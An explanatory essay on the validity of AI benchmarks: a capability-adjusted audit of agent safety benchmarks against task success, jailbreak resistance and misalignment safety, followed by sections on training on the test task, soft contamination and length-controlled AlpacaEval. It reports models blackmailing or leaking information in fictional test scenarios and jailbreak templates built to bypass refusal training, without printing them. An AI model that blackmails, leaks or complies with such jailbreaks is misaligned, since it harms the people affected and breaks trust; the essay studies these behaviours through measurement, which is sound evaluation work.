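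The first outside criterion is task success on 40 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. A second language model plays the customer, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a 40% error rate for this simulated customer in the retail tasks, including 12% critical errors. The second criterion, misalignment safety, is the share of 100 decisions, all in fictional scenarios, in which the model avoids blackmailing someone or leaking information. The third, jailbreak safety, uses 50 forbidden requests, each placed in three "jailbreak" templates, which are wordings designed to get past a model's training to refuse. The requests and scoring come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The score measures how much useful information a response gives.

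### Partial rank correlation, step by step

The audit uses a rank-based version of partial correlation. Five invented models show how it works:

| Model | Capability rank | Score rank | Criterion rank | Score residual | Criterion residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

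1. Rank the models on capability, the safety score and the criterion, giving tied models the average of their ranks.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts score rank from capability rank, and keep the errors of prediction, called residuals. Here the line is 0.6 + 0.8 × capability rank. It predicts 1.4 for model A, whose actual rank is 2, so the residual is 0.6.
3. Do the same for the criterion. In this example the line happens to be identical.
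4. Correlate the two columns of residuals.

Before adjustment, the score and the criterion correlate at 0.70. After adjustment, the Pearson correlation between their residuals is only 0.17, which matches the partial correlation formula: (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80)/(1 − 0.80²).

Wang and colleagues rank the residuals again before correlating them, which gives a correlation of 0.30 in the example. The classic procedure, which *Atypical gaze patterns in autistic adults* describes for eye-tracking data, skips the second ranking. Ranking residuals can bring back some of the influence that the regression removed, a problem that *Are your covariates under control?* examines with simulated data. The example's criterion residuals are uncorrelated with capability, but their ranks correlate with it at −0.10. The choice barely changes the audit's main result. On the 18 models with complete data, AgentHarm's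 adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety is +0.75 with the second ranking and +0.74 without it. The choice matters a little more for misalignment safety, where the correlation for R-Judge specificity goes from +0.41 to +0.49 and the one for InjecAgent from +0.47 to +0.41.

Wang and colleagues shuffle the criterion residuals among the models 99,999 times and recalculate the correlation each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one. This test is approximate. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that an exact test would require the true effect of the third variable, because residuals from an estimated effect depend on one another and so aren't fully interchangeable. *Permutation tests for experimental data* adds that statisticians have no generally accepted way of shuffling data in this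 situation. The shuffling also treats the models as independent, although many share a developer.

These are the results for each criterion. The top row gives ordinary correlations, and the others are adjusted for capability.

| | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (unadjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
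| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

### Task success and statistical power

More knowledgeable models did better at customer service (+0.60, p = 0.005), but no safety score had a detectable association with task success after adjustment. A distinct measure of safety should show this pattern, which makes task success a discriminant check in Campbell and Fiske's terms. Refusing to order a fake passport has no obvious bearing on whether a model can process a refund, so a strong remaining correlation would suggest that the safety score reflected some general competence that MMLU and GPQA did not measure.

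The trouble is that the audit could easily have missed a real association. Its minimum detectable effect is about 0.62 at 18 models, which means that the true correlation would have to be that large for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A standard approximation gives the same figure:

$$\rho_{\min} \approx \tanh\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 18 models, an observed correlation is significant if it exceeds about 0.47. But observed correlations vary widely around the true one, so the true correlation must be well above 0.47 for most panels to give a significant result. Wang and colleagues estimate that they would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. By the same approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 requires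 about 85 independent models.

The uncertainty intervals are wide. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with task success could be anywhere from −0.79 to +0.23. At the lower end, models that complete fewer harmful tasks would be much worse at customer service than other models with the same knowledge, which would matter to a developer. A correlation can be called negligible only if its whole interval lies close to zero. Narrowing the interval to ±0.20 around an estimate of zero would require nearly 100 independent models.

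Even a precisely estimated zero association between a safety score and task success after adjustment would not show that the score measures safety, because a score made up of capability plus random noise would give the same result. The discriminant check can show that a safety score contains too much general competence, but only a relationship with some other measure of safety can show that the score also reflects safety.

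### AgentHarm and jailbreak safety

Among 19 models, AgentHarm scores have a correlation of +0.72 with jailbreak safety after adjusting for knowledge tests (p = 0.0005). This probably isn't just the luckiest of nine comparisons, since multiplying the p-value by nine still gives only about 0.005. Wang and colleagues don't make that claim, because they planned later stages of the study after seeing earlier results.

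The correlation is convergent evidence, since AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm through tool use and the jailbreak test through conversation. When seven language models classified the tests from neutral descriptions, all seven put both under "harm blocking". The correlation suggests that AgentHarm captures a tendency to comply or refuse that also appears in conversation and isn't explained by MMLU and GPQA scores. It isn't evidence that a model with a good AgentHarm score will resist prompt injection or refrain from blackmail. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety was only +0.13.

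Shared flaws could account for some of the agreement. Both tests use OpenAI models as graders, but that seems to matter little. A Gemini model graded the jailbreak responses almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), and replacing the official AgentHarm score with Gemini's judgement of how often each model refused the tasks still gave +0.67. Some models may also refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Wang and colleagues checked this with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AgentHarm safety had almost no association with refusing the harmless requests (−0.01, 17 models). Incompetence is harder to rule out, because a clumsy answer counts as safe on both tests and the adjustment covers only knowledge.

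Missing data weaken the result further. Two models with jailbreak scores have no usable AgentHarm result. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 for all the values Wang and colleagues filled in for them. But if both models had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm safety, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to +0.90, which includes zero.

### Correlations in small panels

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety disappeared when the audit included more models. It was −0.64 across the seven models in an early version, which suggested that models that refused harmful tasks were also prone to raising false alarms about safe ones. Across 18 models it was +0.02. In a quarter of all seven-model subsets of those 18, the correlation is at least 0.5 in absolute value, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated. The correlation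 between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was also unstable, falling from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across 20.

The benchmarks still disagree, even though the trade-off disappears. Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm safety of the 18 models (0.89) and the worst R-Judge specificity (0.04). R-Judge and InjecAgent correlate at only +0.30, although Yuan and colleagues took 414 of R-Judge's records from InjecAgent. Noise from the choice of items probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since random halves of each of these three benchmarks rank the models almost identically. A developer who replaced one benchmark with another would often choose a different model.

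An earlier study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), found even less agreement when it compared 12 newer models on four benchmarks, including AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10. However, the AgentDojo scores may be inverted. The study calculates attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value, but Debenedetti and colleagues describe the security function as checking whether the attacker's goal *has* been met. An inversion would explain why GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to fall for every AgentDojo attack and no InjecAgent attack. With a correction for ties, *W* is about 0.19 for the scores as published and about 0.56 with the AgentDojo scores flipped.

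Larger panels can also change the apparent effect of capability. On the original panel of 21 models, capability and misalignment safety had a correlation of −0.44, meaning that more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail or leak. Wang and colleagues then added 19 models, mostly newer ones, and the correlation across all 40 was −0.16. Among the 19 added models alone, it was +0.07.

These results don't show that the link between knowledge and misbehaviour has weakened in newer models. The interval for the change, from −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero, so the link may never have been as strong as −0.44, or it may not have weakened at all. The figure of −0.16 isn't an independent check either, because more than half of the 40 models are the ones that first suggested the pattern.

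### Models from the same developer

The number of models in a panel overstates how much information it contains, because models from one developer tend to share training data and safety training, so their scores are likely to be similar. Six of the original 22 models come from OpenAI, and three each come from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. In the extreme case where each developer's models were identical, the 19 models behind the AgentHarm result would amount to eight observations, one per developer, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant.

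One remedy is to resample developers instead of models. Wang and colleagues draw eight developers with replacement, include all of each drawn developer's models, and recalculate the correlation. They do this for every possible draw and report the range of the middle 95% of results. For AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, the range is +0.17 to +0.97, so the association is probably positive but could be weak or nearly perfect. Intervals from so few groups also tend to be too narrow.

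Desai and colleagues resampled their 31 model families for the same reason. BBQ's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks, with a narrow interval of 0.07 to 0.23 for the difference.

Resampling developers makes the uncertainty more realistic, but it doesn't hold the developer fixed. A separate comparison in the audit does, by calculating the correlation between capability and safety within each developer's models. This is stratification, and the expanded panel has six developers with at least four models each:

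| Developer | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

The averages near zero combine strong positive and strong negative correlations. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved better on both criteria, while more capable Mistral models behaved worse. Each figure is very uncertain. Mistral's −1.00 is based on four models, and two unrelated rankings of four models will match perfectly or be exact opposites one time in twelve.

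DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, which come from different developers, have similar capability scores but score 0.19 and 0.99 on misalignment safety. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in misalignment safety ranks and more than half of the variation in jailbreak safety ranks. Safety training is a plausible cause, but the audit can't separate its effect from those of other differences between developers.

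If differences in safety come from safety training, comparing only models from the same developer would be the wrong way to test a safety benchmark, because it would remove much of the real variation, which would be between developers. This comparison is more useful for testing whether capability itself changes behaviour, because it keeps differences in company policy from being mistaken for effects of capability.

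### How the choice of metric changes the result

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that labels every record unsafe has perfect recall. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, 52.7%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models in the audit score below that, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model with the highest specificity, o3-mini, clears 97% of the safe records but scores only 0.702 because it misses more of the unsafe ones.

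F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so a model that always answers "unsafe" can score well. Yuan and colleagues compared 11 models with random guessing, which scores 0.513, and four beat it. Only GPT-4o, at 0.745, would have beaten a model that always answered "unsafe". Llama 2 7B scored above random guessing overall, but on the prompt-injection records it correctly labelled 91.5% of the unsafe ones and only 7.5% of the safe ones.

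Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability also depends on the metric. F1 correlates with MMLU at +0.76 and balanced accuracy at +0.71, but specificity at only +0.16. Someone could therefore defend R-Judge against the charge of safetywashing by reporting specificity, but a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect score on that metric.

Adjusting for capability doesn't solve this problem. Across 18 models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge scores and misalignment safety is +0.41 when R-Judge is scored by specificity and −0.46 when it is scored by recall. Neither is statistically significant. The signs can differ because a model that is quicker to call a record unsafe gains recall and loses specificity, so both metrics depend on this tendency as well as on how well the model distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones. The correlation is +0.19 with balanced accuracy, which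 doesn't reward calling every record safe or every record unsafe.

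## Newer and older models at equal compute, and training on the test task

Adjusting for a capability score has a weakness, because the score is computed from benchmark results. If some models do well on MMLU because their developers gave them practice at multiple-choice questions, that practice affects any capability score that includes MMLU, and so every adjustment made with it. To estimate how large such effects are, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared newer and older language models trained with the same amount of computation. They asked whether the newer models were really better or had just had more practice at the kinds of task that benchmarks use.

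### Test data and test tasks

A model has been trained on the test data when a benchmark's questions end up in its training set, so it can score well by recalling the answers. Researchers call this contamination and agree that it is an error. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks when deciding how to train a model, which may never see a test question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

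Training on the test task takes several forms. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data (example requests paired with good replies) to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a more direct method, selecting pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

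Training on the test task can raise a score without improving the property the benchmark is meant to measure. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions learns to compare four options and reply with a letter, which helps it on MMLU regardless of how much it knows about law or biology.

### The regression

The main panel consists of 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these training practices around then. They fitted the following equation to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps:

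$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

- *A* is the model's accuracy.
- *C* is pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For Llama 2 70B this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but saw 15 trillion tokens, so its figure is 7.2 × 10²³ and the two count as near equals.
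- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four options.
- *c* is a threshold. A model with less compute than this is only guessing, so the "max" sets its gain from compute to zero.
- α is how much accuracy rises with each further unit of log compute above the threshold.
- *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.
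- ε is noise.

Suppose α is 0.20 for every tenfold increase in compute and the threshold is 10²² operations. An older model with 10²³ operations should then score 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 on MMLU. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 0.523. In the equation, the lead is the same at every level of compute. This is a simplification, but the equation still explains 94% of the variance in MMLU scores and 90% in GSM8K scores.

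Newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Both leads are statistically significant, with standard errors that treat each model family as one group. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave leads of 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and 14.6 to 15.8 points on GSM8K.

### Equalising a variable that nobody could measure

Conditioning on compute therefore did not remove the gap. This ruled out the explanation that newer models score higher because developers train them with more compute. The gap could still come from better architectures, cleaner data, or more training on the test tasks.

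Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't add task practice to the regression as another variable, because most developers don't disclose their training data and nobody has a scale for how much a given training method counts as training on the test task. Without a measurement, they couldn't stratify by task practice either, and a sensitivity analysis could only have shown how strong the unmeasured variable would have to be to explain the gap.

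So they instead changed the variable by fine-tuning every model (training it further) on the same large set of task data. They expected models with little practice to catch up and models with a lot to gain almost nothing. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public collections.

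After this treatment, newer and older models differed by 0.5 points on each benchmark, with the newer models behind on MMLU. Neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had been guessing before it improved by double digits.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between models. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model was at chance level. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same line. Models moved by 4.8 places on average in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16. Newer models had raised the best score attainable at each level of compute, but the adjustment shrank this gain, measured as the area between the old and new curves, to about a sixth on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

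Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a gap when they divided the same 56 models by language instead of release date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all the models equally removed this gap too, so the pattern is not specific to release date. The two groupings overlap only partly, since Baichuan and InternLM are older but bilingual, while Gemma and Llama 3 are newer but trained mainly on English.

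### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task explains the gap, fine-tuning some older models on task data should produce a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the older models with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data, and compared the copies with untouched older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than those between the actual newer and older models, as expected if some newer models had no special training on the task. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

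The experiment shows that training on the test task can produce a gap of the right size, and that the adjustment can remove it. The second result is a less demanding test than it sounds, because the copies gained their advantage from the same data that the adjustment uses, while newer models gained theirs from other data mixed into pretraining.

A related test used a classifier to distinguish newer models from older ones by their compute and accuracy alone. It was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, where guessing would give 50%. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right only about 52% of the time with either benchmark. This evidence is modest because there were so few models, particularly for MMLU, where the classifier was not very accurate even before the fine-tuning.

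The other check left the models alone and changed the questions. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, normally use "cloze" scoring. The model never sees a list of options. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both benchmarks in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in points:

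| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The questions and correct answers are the same in all three columns, so the change in layout produced the lead of 11 or 12 points. Conversely, switching MMLU to cloze scoring reduced the gap to 0.8 points.

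I find this the most persuasive part of the paper, because no fine-tuning is involved in the first two columns.

The cloze result also counts against contamination as the main cause. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers should assign them higher probability under cloze scoring too, but the newer models' lead almost disappeared. The newer models seem to be better at answering multiple-choice questions, with little gain in knowledge.

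### The causal assumptions

An appendix to the paper sets out what has to be true for these results to identify a cause. It assumes the following relationships:

```
release date   →  compute, task practice, score
compute        →  task practice, score
task practice  →  score
```

The direct arrow from release date to score represents everything else that changed over time, such as better architectures. Task practice is a mediator here, although the paper's title calls it a confounder. Anyone measuring how much scores have risen since 2023 would lose a real part of the rise by equalising task practice. But if the question is whether newer models know more, practice is a rival explanation for the same scores.

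With *T* for task practice and *f* and *g* for curves that depend on compute, the model is

$$T = f(C) + \phi N + \delta, \qquad A = g(C) + \psi N + \gamma T + \eta + \epsilon$$

Here η is a constant, and δ and ε are noise. Fine-tuning sets *T* to the same value *t* for every model, so γ*T* becomes a constant. Any remaining difference between newer and older models at equal compute is ψ, the direct effect of release date. Subtracting each model's score after fine-tuning from its score before gives the other part, γφ, the effect of release date through task practice.

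| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Effect through task practice, in points (standard error) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct effect, in points (standard error) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The direct effect is close to zero in both cases, but the GSM8K estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points, so up to a third of the original 19-point lead could still reflect something other than task practice. The MMLU interval is much narrower, from about −2 to +1.

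These estimates assume that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining, and the classifier test is the evidence for this. They also assume saturation, meaning that each model gets enough task data for its earlier practice to stop mattering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the older models caught up with the newer ones, which suggests that the data sufficed. But the same result could occur if newer models kept some advantage from earlier practice and were slightly worse in other ways.

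The equations also add the same number of points for each unit of task practice at every level of compute, but another result in the paper suggests that the benefit varies. On MMLU, fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 examples lowered the threshold *c* from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰. A constant bonus would have raised every score without changing the threshold. The 7.1 points are therefore best read as an average for this panel, and the figure could differ for a panel with a different range of compute.

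### Whether fine-tuning erases real differences

Fine-tuning removed the gap between newer and older models, but models trained with more compute still scored higher. The regression also explained more of the variance in the adjusted scores than it had before, 98.9% on MMLU and 95.8% on GSM8K. These results count against the objection that heavy fine-tuning makes all models alike and so would close the gap whatever its cause.

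It also failed to remove some gaps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks without collecting new training data for them:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 or less |

The remaining leads on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant. They could reflect real progress or poorly matched fine-tuning data. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after fine-tuning and was no longer significant. This supports the poor-match explanation for MMLU Pro, but nobody ran a similar test on MATH. If we always attribute the gaps that close to task practice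 and the ones that remain to unsuitable data, no result could ever show real progress.

A more specific worry is that the same fine-tuning may suit older models better. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long pretraining can make a model more fragile. A version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than an earlier version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but 2–3% worse after both were instruction-tuned. Newer models tend to be pretrained on more tokens for their size, with 24,000 per parameter for Qwen 2 0.5B compared with about 290 for Llama 2 7B.

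The panel shows signs of this problem. The standard fine-tuning settings lowered the accuracy of the Qwen 2 models and four other newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned these at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. They then gave the newer models an advantage by trying five learning rates on each and keeping the one with the best MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. The difference between newer and older models moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points. Sensitivity to fine-tuning settings may hide about a point of real progress on MMLU, but it can't explain the loss of a seven-point lead.

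Even a fair adjustment changes what the score means. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call the adjusted quantity a model's potential, as opposed to its out-of-the-box performance. They fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

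Fine-tuning could have created this agreement. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. Among base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the adjusted scores reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker among instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, because it tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

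After fine-tuning, benchmarks from different fields agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same field, and a single component explained 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is good convergent evidence but poor discriminant evidence. The adjusted scores give little reason to think that a medical benchmark and a mathematics benchmark measure different things. They are still useful for choosing a model to adapt, but the unadjusted score is more useful to someone who plans to use a model as it is, because that user also benefits from the model's practice on the task.

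### Near-duplicates in the training data

The distinction between test data and test tasks is not always sharp. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. Developers' usual filters look for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

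Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples. In one version, 500 of these were semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half, which they had not seen in training, these models scored higher than models fine-tuned on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of the Olmo 3 difference arose because the model fine-tuned on clean data got worse during training.

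These gains complicate the common practice of treating success on items outside the training data as evidence of general skill. The items here were new, but the improvement may still have been specific to the benchmark. In a separate experiment with larger gains on MuSR, Olmo 3 did not improve on a second set of detective puzzles, though this is weak evidence because it was close to guessing on those puzzles throughout. The gains on MBPP did carry over to another programming benchmark, HumanEval, where duplicates raised accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%. That looks more like the effect of ordinary programming practice.

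The amount of duplication may also be unrealistic. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied this rate to 125 MuSR items at once, so MuSR-like problems made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, although they had found no duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched.

Equal fine-tuning would correct for soft contamination only if every model learned from the shared data what some had already learned from the duplicates. Fine-tuning on general multiple-choice questions might not achieve this for a benchmark with its own style of puzzle. This matters less for the MMLU result because soft contamination should also have helped newer models under cloze scoring, where they had almost no lead.

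### Reasoning models

The models in the original panel date from 2024 or earlier, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to models with such training. They first had to address a weakness in the method, because fine-tuning on task data can have quite different effects depending on the dataset chosen. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% across the datasets.

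Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model trains on that question to learn the format, then answers each benchmark question many times and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. Since this method trains on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

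According to the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models this extra training, the gap almost vanished. Some of the 27 points may come from differences in prompts and settings, because the original scores come from different papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, still led consistently on all four benchmarks, so the procedure does not make every model score the same.

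This extends the finding to reasoning benchmarks, but only for small models with downloadable weights. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy, so the method can't readily be applied to many leading models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that if a developer has trained on proprietary task data, outsiders may have no comparable data for bringing the other models up to the same level.

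## Win rates adjusted for answer length

Answer length is much easier to adjust for than training on the test task, since anyone can count words. Deciding whether to adjust for it is the difficult part. A long answer may be padded, or it may be long because it contains more of what the user asked for.

The problem is most pressing when one language model judges the answers of others. In AlpacaEval, a popular evaluation that works this way, a model could gain many points just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction that predicts what a model would have scored if its answers had been as long as its opponent's.

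### From 805 judgements to a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

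AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because the human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues think the judge could be exploited this way much more than people could.

The preference for longer answers may come from the data that developers use to train models on human feedback. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer was generally the longer one in 14 common datasets of paired answers. They also tested ten reward models, which developers train on such data to score answers. The average score was 4.09 for GPT-4's detailed answers, 3.23 for its ordinary answers and 1.16 for its concise answers. Some of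 this gap could reflect a reasonable preference for fuller answers, but *From Lists to Emojis* reports that such models favour longer answers even when their quality is equal or lower.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, the predicted probability that the model wins is

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

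The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns any number *t* into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%.

- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ is how strongly length affects the judge.
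- In the instruction term, γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients allow the model to gain or lose ground on difficult instructions.

The adjustment sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction and averages the results:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

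Suppose two models write equally good answers, so that the model and instruction terms are zero, and φ is 0.6. When the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, and the fitted win rate is 61%. At two standard deviations the win rate is 64%, and it stays below 65% however long the answer is. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of 50%.

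Each model has its own length coefficient, so the regression estimates the effect of length by comparing that model's results on different instructions. If a model does better where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's, the regression attributes the improvement to length. The difficulty estimates come from a joint fit across all the models, but each model's other coefficients come from its own 805 results. A new model can therefore join the leaderboard without changing the other models' scores.

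### Verbosity prompts and human votes

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. These are the win rates for five of them, in per cent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Standard: raw | Standard: adjusted | Verbose: raw | Verbose: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
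| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

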